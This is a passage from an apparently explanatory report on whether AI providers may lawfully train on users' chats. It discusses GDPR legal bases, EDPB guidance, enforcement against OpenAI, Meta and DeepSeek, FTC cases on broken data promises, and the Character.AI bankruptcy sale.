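Nearly every consumer chat is personal data for the provider, which holds both the text and the account. Since the SRB judgment treats an opinion as linked to its author, even the engineer's theory about the adhesive is personal data while the provider can connect it to the engineer's account. The engineer has rights over that data, but the plant has none because the GDPR protects only living people. A chat can also contain personal data about people who never used the product, such as the colleague named at the bottom of the notes or Ana's doctor.

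For a consumer account, the provider is the controller. Ana has no duties under the GDPR when she asks about her own health, because the regulation exempts purely personal activity. The exemption does not cover the provider.

If a clinic's booking app runs on a provider's API, the clinic is the controller for its patients' messages and the provider is a processor. A provider that trained its general model on the messages would be pursuing its own purpose, since the clinic only wanted to take bookings. Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the rules by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. The provider would then need its own legal basis, would have to inform the patients and answer their requests, and could be fined for failing to do so.

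The clinic's permission would not change this. Turning on data sharing would authorise the provider to receive the messages for training, but the training would still serve the provider. Under conditions the French regulator, CNIL, set out in 2022, the customer must check that the new use is compatible with the original purpose and agree to it in writing, and the processor becomes the controller for that use. A provider that fine-tunes a model solely for the clinic, at the clinic's request, remains a processor. The provider's role is less clear when it trains a safety classifier on many customers' messages, because the classifier protects the clinic's app as well as the provider's business.

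### Which legal basis?

The GDPR requires a controller to have at least one of six legal bases for processing personal data. Three of them cover legal obligations, emergencies and public tasks, which don't fit commercial training. The other three are consent, contract and legitimate interests.

Consent must be a free, specific and informed choice that the person expresses through a clear action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count, so Anthropic's switch, which was already on when existing users first saw it, would be poor evidence of consent. People can also withdraw consent at any time, which makes it an awkward basis for training, because the influence of their data cannot easily be removed from a trained model.

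The contract basis covers processing that is necessary to deliver what the person ordered. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's highest court held that such processing must be objectively indispensable to the service. A chatbot can answer Ana's question without training on it, so this basis is also a poor fit for training.

Providers therefore tend to rely on legitimate interests. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the EDPB how this basis applies to AI models, because national authorities had no common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out a three-step test, and the provider must pass every step.

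#### Purpose

The interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real at the time. The EDPB cites developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example, so a chatbot provider should pass this step easily. A provider that says only that it wants to "improve the service" has a weaker case that it stated its interest clearly.

#### Necessity

Training must actually serve the provider's legitimate interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to serve it. Regulators also consider whether the amount of personal data is proportionate. A critic can argue that training only on volunteers' conversations would be less intrusive. Kleine Buening and colleagues improved a model with 14,000 conversations, and a provider with hundreds of millions of users could get that many from volunteers.

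The provider can reply that volunteers are unrepresentative, and that rare languages and unusual problems appear only in a large pool. None of the experiments on user feedback compared volunteers' chats with everyone's, so they do not settle the point. Since the provider has to demonstrate necessity, it should run that comparison. It would also have to explain why it could not train on artificial conversations, or on chats from which it had removed more detail.

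#### Balance

The interests and rights of the people whose data is used must not outweigh the provider's interest. Regulators consider the kind of data, how its use could affect those people, and whether they could reasonably expect that use.

Some of these factors favour the provider. It has a direct relationship with its users and can tell each of them about training, whereas a company that scrapes websites usually cannot. The effect on any one user is normally small, and the improved model benefits many people. If users can refuse without losing features, those who object strongly can keep their inputs out of training.

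Other factors favour the users. People put things in a chat that they would never post publicly, and most respondents to Tran and colleagues' survey considered such conversations sensitive. According to the EDPB, mentioning training in a privacy policy is not enough to make people expect it. It also matters that training on a chat changes the model for every customer, not only the service to the person who wrote it. The colleague and the doctor have no relationship with the provider and cannot use an opt-out that is open only to the account holder.

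A provider can tip the balance in its favor with extra safeguards, but measures the law already requires don't count. For instance, everyone already has a right to object for reasons connected with their own situation. An opt-out that needs no reason goes further, particularly if the provider offers it before training begins and gives people enough time to use it. Masking names and keeping chats for less time also help.

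Under this test, a provider has a reasonable case for training on the chats of adults who write about their own affairs, receive a clear notice and can easily refuse. Google's use of a single setting for both chat history and training is harder to defend. The case is weakest for training on what users write about other people.

### Old chats and new purposes

A controller must specify its purposes when it collects personal data. Unless it has consent, it may later use the data only for purposes compatible with the original ones. The GDPR's factors for judging compatibility include the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the person, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation.

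If a provider told Ana at sign-up that it trains on chats, training is one of the original purposes and she cannot object that the purpose changed. The test matters when a company changes its policy. Anthropic avoided most of this problem in 2025 by excluding old chats from its new training programme unless the user resumed them. For resumed chats, a regulator would have to decide whether the pop-up notice was clear enough about what would happen to users' older messages.

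The clinic's patients have a stronger complaint. Compatibility would be difficult to show because booking an appointment has little to do with improving a general model, the context is medical, and the patients never dealt with the provider. The opinion leaves regulators to assess whether purposes are compatible in individual cases.

### Health and other sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing certain kinds of data, including health, sexual orientation, religion, political opinions and trade union membership, unless one of its own exceptions applies. Legitimate interests is not among those exceptions, so a provider that passes the three-step test can still break the law by training on data about Ana's epilepsy.

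For private companies, the most relevant exceptions are explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public", which does not include a private chat. Ana could give explicit consent, but leaving a general training setting on is not explicit consent to the use of her diagnosis. If she wrote about a friend's illness, the consent would have to come from the friend.

The EDPB cites a strict rule from the 2023 Meta case. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. A chat provider can argue that its case differs because it stores conversations separately and can filter them before training. That argument depends on how well the filter works. If 5% of a million chats mentioned health and the filter removed 98% of those, a thousand would remain,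 and each would need an exception.

This is probably the most serious legal obstacle to training on chats by default in Europe. Providers would likely struggle to remove it completely, since many health details are ordinary words and the published version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter has no category for illness. If regulators applied the rule literally, they would stop most such training. Applying it loosely would in effect create an exception that the GDPR does not contain, though the EU is now considering adding one.

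### What a user can demand afterwards

Users can ask a provider for a copy of their data, ask it to delete the data, and object to its use. The provider normally has a month to respond. If it relies on legitimate interests and a user objects, it must stop using the data unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

This right covers data the provider already holds. A setting that excludes only new conversations, like OpenAI's, is therefore narrower than the right. To protect older chats, a European user who has switched training off can send a separate objection that mentions them.

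De-identification protects Ana from strangers, but it can also make her rights under the GDPR harder to use. If a provider can no longer tell which conversations in its training pipeline came from her, the GDPR doesn't require it to keep extra information just to find them. She can supply details that would help, such as a distinctive passage, but she would have to reveal the passage again to get it removed.

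Whether a customer can exercise data rights over a finished model depends on whether its weights contain her data. *Large language models and data protection*, a 2024 explainer from the campaign group Privacy International, argues that AI companies struggle to comply with data rights because of how language models work. The Hamburg data protection authority suggested in summer 2024 that those rights may not apply to the model itself.

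### Do the weights contain personal data?

#### The Hamburg paper

The Hamburg authority's discussion paper, published in July 2024, argues that a large language model stores no personal data. Training breaks names and sentences into tokens, and the weights record relationships between tokens. No single token or weight refers to a person the way a customer number does. When a model produces a correct fact about someone, the authority regards this as a new output, not the retrieval of a stored record. It accepts that researchers can sometimes extract training text, but doubts that such extraction is a reasonably likely way of identifying people.

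The authority therefore concludes that storing a model is not processing personal data, and that people can exercise their rights over inputs and outputs but not over the model. It also concludes that unlawful training does not by itself make it unlawful for someone else to use the model. It still requires a legal basis for the training itself.

#### Opinion 28/2024

The EDPB rejected the general claim five months later. In its view, a model trained on personal data may hold some of that data "absorbed" in its weights, and information can relate to a person even in machine-readable form. This is a good reply to the argument about tokens, because a digital photograph can show a person's face even though no single byte of it refers to anybody.

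A model can still be anonymous if there is only an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain such data through ordinary queries, intentionally or not. Regulators assess this case by case, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice can never qualify, because it is designed to reproduce that person's data.

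The Hamburg authority is probably right that most individual facts leave no recoverable trace. But Furukawa and Oprea's experiments suggest that fine-tuning on conversations can make some facts recoverable, so a developer could hardly call the risk insignificant without testing its own model.

The developer has to supply the evidence. The opinion gives examples of what regulators should look for:

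- how the developer chose its sources and limited the personal data in them;
- what it did in training to make people less identifiable, and whether it used methods such as differential privacy;
- how the model performed against current attacks, including extraction and membership inference;
- its assessment of the risks to people, any advice from its data protection officer, and the information it gave to companies that deploy the model.

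If these documents don't show that the measures worked, a regulator may find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. A claim on a website that a model is "anonymous" therefore has little value without test results to support it.

#### After unlawful training

According to the EDPB, whether people may use a model that its developer trained unlawfully depends on who runs the model and whether it still contains personal data.

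| Situation | Position under the opinion |
|---|---|
| The developer runs a model that still contains personal data | Regulators decide in each case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too |
| Another company runs such a model | It must have made an appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully, for example by looking at the data's source and at any finding by a regulator or court |
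| Someone anonymises the model before anyone uses it | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the earlier breach should not affect that use |

The second row could matter most to businesses in practice. A clinic that builds its app on a commercial model would be expected to ask how the developer obtained its training data, and to ask more thoroughly if its use of the model is risky.

In the third row, the EDPB comes close to Hamburg's conclusion. Critics can fairly object that this position lets a developer train unlawfully, anonymise the model afterwards and keep the benefit. Regulators can still punish the original training, but the fine might be less than the model is worth. The EDPB's reasoning is consistent, though, because the GDPR applies only to personal data, and none remain in the anonymised model. The GDPR still applies to conversations that users later have with that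 model.

### How the claims have fared

European regulators have dealt with several AI companies since 2023, but much of the argument has been about public social media posts. Their decisions on chatbots have seldom addressed training.

| Dispute | Data at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy and OpenAI | ChatGPT users' personal data | €15 million fine in 2024; a court annulled it in 2026 |
| Italy and Replika | Chats with a companion bot | €5 million fine in 2025 |
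| Ireland and X | Public posts | X agreed in 2024 to give up some posts; formal inquiry from 2025 |
| Ireland and Meta | Public posts, and questions to Meta AI | Pause in 2024; training began in 2025 |
| Cologne court and Meta | Public posts | The court refused to stop the training in 2025 |
| Italy, Berlin and DeepSeek | Chats and account data | Restriction in Italy and a report to app stores, both in 2025 |

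#### Italy's fine against OpenAI

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data in March 2023, days after a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the Garante found OpenAI had used people's data to train ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis" and had not informed them properly. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

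OpenAI challenged the decision, and a court in Rome suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The judgment depended on which country's regulator had the power to decide. When the Garante began its investigation, OpenAI had no office in the EU, so any national authority could act. OpenAI established itself in Ireland in February 2024, while the case was still open. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country of a company's main EU office leads cross-border cases.

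After the court published its reasoning in May 2026, PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* pointed out that the court had held that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, and had not found the company innocent. OpenAI therefore won without establishing that it had a legal basis for the training, although some early commentary had treated the annulment as a rejection of the Garante's findings. The judgment also gives other companies a reason to open an EU office before an investigation ends.

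The Garante's 2025 fine against Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, dealt more directly with conversations. The authority found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data. It opened a separate investigation into how the company trained its model.

#### Ireland, X and Meta

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead data protection regulator for many of the largest AI providers, because their European offices are in Ireland. In August 2024 it went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed not to use the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August, and the case ended in September. At the same time, the regulator asked the EDPB for its opinion on AI models. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into the training. Like the court case, the inquiry concerned public posts, not private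 conversations with Grok.

The Irish regulator also asked Meta in June 2024 to delay training on Europeans' posts, and Meta did. In 2025, after the EDPB had published its opinion, Meta presented a revised plan that covered adults' public posts and comments and people's questions to Meta AI, but not private messages between friends. Meta offered a simpler objection form, gave longer notice and strengthened its filtering, and the regulator let it begin in May while continuing to monitor it. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of this kind of supervision and argues for its benefits. Such supervision can change a product before launch, unlike a fine imposed several years later. However, it produces few public decisions that a user or another company could rely on.

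#### The Cologne ruling

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer organisation from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia an urgent injunction against Meta's training. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. In balancing the interests, it gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public, that Meta removed details such as full names and contact information, and that people could object or make their profiles private.

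The court also read the ban on processing sensitive data narrowly. Meta was not specifically looking for such data, and where a post mentioned someone else's health, the court held that the ban would apply only once that person asked for its removal from the training data. This is hard to reconcile with the strict rule about mixed datasets. The court examined the facts only to a limited extent because the proceeding was urgent, so another court could decide differently after a full trial.

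The ruling gives chat providers only limited support. Their users cannot have expected strangers to read their conversations, so providers lack the factor that helped Meta most. They could still rely on the fact that the court accepted training as a legitimate interest and treated a good objection process as counting in a provider's favour.

#### DeepSeek and Project Lily

The actions against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot developer, barely touched on training. In January 2025 the Garante restricted DeepSeek's use of Italians' data after the company claimed that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In June the Berlin data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because DeepSeek was sending users' chats and files to China without showing that they would be protected to European standards there. DeepSeek had no office in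 the EU, so the one-stop shop did not apply and each national authority could act against it.

OpenAI does have an Irish office, so a European complaint about Project Lily, the contractor review of ChatGPT conversations that Cox revealed, would go mainly to the Irish regulator. The GDPR lets a provider have people read chats if it has a legal basis and tells users about it. A complainant could still ask why reviewers need to see a summary of the user's memories as well as the prompt, since a controller may use only as much personal data as its purpose requires.

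### The proposal to change the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The part that delayed some duties under the AI Act is already in force, but the proposed changes to the GDPR, which would affect three of the questions above, are not.

#### The definition of personal data

The Commission wanted the GDPR to state that information is not personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. Supporters could present this as writing the SRB judgment into law. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the change in a joint opinion in February 2026. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

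The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and did not change the definition. Part of the idea remains in a proposed Article 25a on pseudonymised data (summarised in Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Such data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people, but would become personal again if the third party passed them to someone who can. A company that processes data on another's behalf would always remain under the GDPR. That would settle that the GDPR covers a contractor who rates coded chats, in line with the EDPB's view. An independent company that bought the same chats for its own training might fall outside the law.

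#### Training as a legitimate interest

The Council also accepted a new Article 88bis, originally Article 88c in the Commission's proposal, which allows companies to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. This was a reversal, since Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April that the member states explicitly opposed such an article.

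The main argument for it is legal certainty. Providers already rely on legitimate interests, but Cornelißen notes that their right to do so was legally contested. Ministers also say the package will cut compliance costs and make European companies more competitive. Some supporters of reform think the Council has done too little. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes an earlier draft for moving much of the reform into explanatory passages and EDPB guidance, which don't have the force of the articles.

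Opponents include noyb, the campaign group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. noyb's *AI*, published two days after the vote, calls the change a "digital expropriation" that would make almost any use of personal data lawful if it had some connection with AI. The change would reach people who have never been customers of an AI company, and chats they wrote decades ago. noyb also disputes the economic case, arguing that American companies hold far more data than European ones and would gain the most. In November a coalition including the French human rights league LDH asked EU lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification.

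noyb argues that the article would automatically assume that the company's interest is stronger in the balancing step. Cornelißen reads the article as keeping that step, because it refers to the existing legal basis, which includes balancing. Cornelißen's reading fits the reported wording better. But the article would make it much harder to argue that a particular AI product does not serve a legitimate interest, and it might encourage courts to give that interest more weight.

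The right to object may matter more to someone who wants to keep a chat out of training. The Commission's version included an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. The Council's text instead refers to the ordinary right in Article 21, which requires people to give reasons related to their own situation and lets a company refuse on compelling grounds. The Council would extend that right to AI processing on any legal basis, but noyb says the reference adds nothing to what the law already requires.

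#### Sensitive data

The Council would allow health and other sensitive data to remain in training material if the company did not set out to collect them. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

This would remove much of the legal risk in training on ordinary chats. How much risk it removes depends on the meaning of "incidental", since a provider that collects millions of conversations knows that many will be about illness. The provider of a general chatbot could argue that it never sought Ana's diagnosis, but the provider of an app that asks about symptoms could not. Ana would also lose the protection of explicit consent and would have to rely on the filter to find her diagnosis.

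#### Where the proposal stands

noyb says Germany supported the AI article, while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. These accounts can both be true because the vote was on the whole package, and Germany's reported objections were mainly about trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

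The European Parliament has yet to take a position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) described its political camps in October as still far apart. Parliament expects to agree on one in February 2027 and would then negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission. Until any changes take effect, providers have to justify training on European chats under the existing GDPR.

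## How the United States and other countries enforce data promises

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Federal law does not usually require a provider to have a legal basis for training on Ana's question about epilepsy, so much depends on what the provider told its users. If it broke a promise to them, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can take action.

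### Broken promises as deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

In a January 2024 post titled *AI Companies: Uphold Your Privacy and Confidentiality Commitments*, FTC staff wrote that a company selling access to AI models may be breaking the law if it promises not to train on customers' data and then does so, directly or through a workaround. The promise can appear in a contract, an advertisement or an online marketplace. A business that relied on OpenAI's public privacy page could therefore complain to the FTC if OpenAI broke a promise made there, even if the page was not part of the business's contract.

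The post covers business customers as well as individuals. It warns that a provider that takes commercially significant information from them may also be competing unfairly, and it notes that a provider could infer a customer's size and growth from its API use, much as Chavez argued. The unfair competition theory would protect information such as the reason the adhesive fails, which data protection law mostly ignores, but the post cites no case in which the FTC has used the theory against an AI provider.

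In a second post, from February 2024, the FTC warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts training on customers' data and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. The main precedent dates from 2004, when the FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, with changing its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data without telling them. A company cannot unilaterally drop a promise under which it collected data.

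Anthropic's 2025 change would probably pass this test for new chats, since the company announced it and made every user choose. Resumed chats are more doubtful, because the January post calls for clear notice and "affirmative express consent" for a new use of old data, and the switch allowing training was on by default.

#### Whether the guidance still stands

Both posts express staff views and are not binding. Since 2025 the FTC has removed much of what it published under Lina Khan, its chair during the Biden administration. Common Dreams reports that the removals included material about privacy suits against Amazon and Microsoft. Bellan (2025), in *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source*, names three deleted posts on AI, but not the two 2024 posts on data promises. Both appear to have still been online in mid-2026.

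The FTC's willingness to act has changed more than the law has. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review past orders and seek to change any that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that people could use to produce fake reviews, because the complaint did not describe a violation. DiResta (2026) concludes in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the agency has become reluctant to restrict AI tools but still pursues companies that make false statements. Breaking a promise not to train on customer inputs would be the kind of conduct the FTC still pursues.

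A vague promise is harder to enforce. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI systems that secretly distort their answers, under which a disclosure buried in terms of service would not be enough. If the FTC took the same view of training, though, a provider that trained on customer inputs would have a poor defence if its contract mentioned only using them to "improve" its services.

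### Orders to delete models

The FTC can require a company to destroy models built on data it obtained unlawfully. Lawyers call this "algorithmic disgorgement", and Mintz (2024) uses the term in its account of the January post. The table lists the main early cases.

| Company | What customers were entitled to expect | What the FTC alleged | What the settlement required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo storage app (2021) | Face recognition only if they turned it on; deletion of photos when they closed an account | It was on by default for most users, the company built face recognition models with their photos, and it kept photos from closed accounts | Deletion of those photos and of the models |
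| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its Kurbo app (2022) | Notice to parents and their consent, which the law requires for children under 13 | The app collected data on children as young as eight without valid consent | Deletion of the data and of any models built on it; $1.5 million |
| Ring, Amazon's home camera company (2023) | Private videos | Staff and contractors could watch videos, and Ring trained algorithms on them without consent | Deletion of models and other products derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed; $5.8 million |
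| Amazon's Alexa (2023) | Deletion of voice recordings on request | Amazon kept some of the data, and held children's recordings indefinitely | Deletion of certain recordings and inactive child accounts; a ban on using such data to train; $25 million |

The Ring case is the closest match to a chatbot provider that trains on conversations, because Ring trained on its customers' own recordings. The January post cites the Alexa case when it mentions deleting models, but that settlement mainly restricted future training, which is much easier for a company to accept.

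What each company paid depended on the law it broke. WW and Amazon paid penalties under a children's privacy statute, while Ring's money went to customer refunds. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5 alone, and Everalbum paid nothing. A provider that broke its promise to adults might therefore lose more from an order to delete a model than from a fine. The orders in these cases concerned specialised systems that were far cheaper to replace than a leading language model.

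#### OkCupid's photos

The most recent case concerns the dating app OkCupid. Its privacy policy said it would share personal data only with certain kinds of companies, or after telling users and letting them opt out. But according to the FTC, OkCupid gave an unrelated company nearly three million user photos, along with location and other data, and placed no limits on their use. Inside Privacy identifies the recipient as Clarifai, an AI company in which an OkCupid founder had invested. Global Dating Insights reports that Clarifai's founder had asked for the photos to train AI.

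The transfer took place in 2014, and the FTC opened its investigation in 2019. The agency had to go to court to make OkCupid hand over information, and settled the case only in March 2026. The FTC alleges that OkCupid and its affiliate Match tried to obstruct the investigation, and that OkCupid denied any involvement with the recipient when a news story revealed that the recipient held the data. The companies admitted no wrongdoing.

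The settlement bars both companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. It includes no fine, according to Global Dating Insights' *FTC Settles with Match Group Over OkCupid User Data Sharing*. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* treats the case as a return to ordinary deception claims, which fits DiResta's account.

Clarifai was not a defendant, so the settlement did not require it to delete anything. But it told the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos and the face recognition models trained on them, according to techandbusinessorg's *Clarifai deletes 3M OkCupid photos after FTC privacy settlement*. By then 12 years had passed, a long time for a model to stay in use.

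### What state law adds

California's privacy act lets residents opt out of the sale of their data and its sharing for targeted advertising. A provider that trains its own model on its users' chats does neither. Californians can ask a provider to delete their chats, and the act limits companies to using data in ways compatible with the reasons they collected it. But the act gives no general right to refuse training, so offering a training switch in a chatbot's settings is mostly a commercial choice by the provider.

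A provider whose chats meet the California Consumer Privacy Act's conditions for deidentified data does not have to find or delete a particular user's chats in its training pipeline. It may lose this exemption if the model's output identifies someone. Since January 2025, the act has specified that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. California has thus rejected the view of Hamburg's data protection authority that a model stores no personal data.

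California's training data transparency act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, including the sources and whether the data include personal information. The act uses the definition of personal information in the state's privacy act, so a developer that trained on properly deidentified chats could report that they contain none. The list of sources should show whether a developer used customers' conversations, though it would not show whether a particular customer's were included. xAI sued to block the act at the end of 2025, arguing among other things that it forces developers to disclose trade secrets.

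From July 2026, Connecticut requires companies covered by its privacy law to state in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models, which should make it harder to rely on the word "improve". The rule does not require them to get consent. Two bills that Congress has not passed would go further. The AI CONSENT Act (2024) would require online platforms to get express consent before training on personal data, and a 2025 bill by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let people sue companies that train on their data without such consent.

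### Customers who sue

Regulators choose which cases to bring, so some customers have gone to court themselves. They struggle to prove their claims because outsiders can rarely see what a company trained on. A suit against LinkedIn collapsed for this reason. In January 2025, a paying customer accused the company of disclosing private messages to others for AI training. The customer alleged breach of contract and a violation of the federal Stored Communications Act, relying heavily on a change to LinkedIn's privacy policy. The customer dropped the case nine days later, after LinkedIn showed evidence that it had not used private messages in this way.

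Wiretapping law may let people sue without proving that an AI provider trained on their data. California forbids outsiders to listen in on a call without everyone's consent and lets victims claim $5,000 per violation. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned the customer service lines of companies such as Verizon complained that Google's software had analysed their calls. Google argued that it was only a tool of the companies, like a tape recorder. In February 2025 a federal judge let the case go ahead because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own AI models, whether or not it had done so.

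This ruling is preliminary, and other judges ask whether the vendor actually used the recording. If the ruling's approach prevails, a business customer would need a contract and provider systems that make training impossible, because a promise not to train would still leave the provider able to do it.

A man sued Otter.ai in August 2025, saying that someone else's Otter assistant had recorded an online meeting he was in. He alleges that Otter used such recordings to train its speech recognition. Otter says in its policy that it trains on de-identified audio, but de-identification does not address his main complaint, that the company recorded the other people in the meeting without their permission. Those people are in the same position as the client whose contract the consultant pasted into a chatbot.

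Figma's customers raised the know-how question in November 2025, when they accused the design software company of enrolling them in AI training by default and exploiting their designs. Figma replied that it trains only with customers' authorisation, removes identifying details, and aims to learn general patterns rather than anyone's particular content. Designers could object that a distinctive pattern may be the valuable part of their work. By the end of 2025, no court had ruled on the merits of the Otter or Figma cases. Novelists also sued Salesforce that autumn, but over training on their books, not on customers' data.

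### When the provider is sold

A promise not to share chats may also fail if the provider goes bankrupt. Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its business up for sale. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had written about self-harm and suicide.

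American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data that a company's privacy policy forbids it to pass on. The company can sell the data only in a way that fits the policy, or with the court's approval after an independent ombudsman has been appointed to advise on privacy. The court must consider the circumstances of the sale and whether it would break other laws. *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* (2025) traces the rule to Toysmart, an online toy shop that failed in 2000 and tried to sell data about children.

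Companies can largely avoid the rule by writing into their policies that data may be transferred in a merger or bankruptcy. Character.AI argues that its policy already permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The attorneys general point to a different statement to users, "we do not sell personal information", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). A policy can contain both statements, and most users would remember only the simpler one.

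The judge at first encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. By the end of November the court had ordered the appointment, according to North Carolina's attorney general, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

#### The contract

On 16 November Character.AI signed a $10 million sale contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed the day before it was selected as bidder (Constantin 2026). According to Rijo (2026), Character.AI's promises to the buyer about users' consent and age checks expired when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period afterwards. The contract also required a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties".

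Forty-two attorneys general, representing 41 states and the District of Columbia, asked the court to reject the sale. They argued that the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data and could resell the chats. Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. User data will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories, but under-18s' accounts and data will not.

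Users with years of conversations may well want to keep them, and the buyer cannot run the service without them. Deleting everything would protect people's privacy but destroy something they value. These reasons justify transferring chats only for users who want to stay, and the company could ask each user before transferring an account. Needing the chats to run the service also does not explain why the buyer should be free to train on them for other products.

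Excluding minors' accounts from the sale addresses part of the states' objection, but it depends on Character.AI knowing who is under 18, so the data of teenagers who gave a false age may be transferred with the adults' data. The sale also includes the AI models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the court should first establish whether the company had a right to the data it used to build them. If minors' chats helped train the models, excluding their accounts does not remove what the models learned from those chats.

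#### What the court may do

The court will hear the objections on 7 and 8 December. The closest precedent favours the company. When the genetic testing firm 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, several states wanted the court to require customers' opt-in consent before their data moved to a new owner. The court declined because the condition might have caused the sale to fail, and only recommended the ombudsman's other safeguards to the buyer, according to Midpage's *Chrome Holding Co* (2025). But that buyer had accepted the existing privacy commitments, and the contract Rijo examined left Character.AI's buyer with no privacy commitments of its own.

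*Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* argues that ombudsmen have disappointed because their task conflicts with bankruptcy's aim of raising money for creditors. Gotberg (2025), in testimony to the Senate, warned against banning data sales only in bankruptcy, since companies would then sell the data beforehand, with less supervision. Gotberg prefers restrictions that apply to every sale. A provider that is bought while solvent can pass its users' chats to the new owner with no judge or ombudsman involved.

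### South Korea, Brazil and China

In 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab, the developer of the chatbot Iruda, 103 million won (a little over $90,000). The company had trained Iruda on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people, who had uploaded their KakaoTalk chats to apps that analysed their relationships. It had not removed names, phone numbers and addresses from the messages. Its privacy policy mentioned the "development of new services", but the regulator held that this wording was not enough for users to expect their chats to train a chatbot. No American or European court or regulator has ruled as directly on vague wording in a chatbot provider's terms.

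South Korea's regulator also acted against DeepSeek, which suspended downloads of its app there in February 2025. The regulator found that the company had sent users' prompts without their consent to a firm in China affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and had given users no way to refuse the use of their prompts for training. It told DeepSeek to have the transferred prompts destroyed. DeepSeek added an opt-out during the investigation, and downloads resumed in April.

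Brazil's best-known case, like the Irish one, concerned public posts. In July 2024 the data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' posts or pay a fine of 50,000 reais a day. The authority objected that Meta informed users poorly, made it hard to opt out and used children's data. It lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify its objection form and exclude under-18s' data. People without Meta accounts could also use the form. The same right would matter to Ana's doctor if a chatbot provider offered it.

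China sets rules for inputs in advance. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to protect what users type and forbid them from unlawfully keeping inputs that identify the user. A national technical standard adds that users must be able to refuse training on their inputs, and that the option should be no more than four clicks from the main screen. Draft rules on human-like AI services, which the internet regulator published in December 2025, would bar providers of companion chatbots from training on users' interactions without separate consent, unless another law allowed it. On paper, that would give a Chinese user of a companion bot more control over training than Character.AI's American users have. The same providers must monitor conversations for content that the state prohibits, so refusing training does not keep the chats private from the authorities.

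## Can a promise not to train be checked, or a breach undone?

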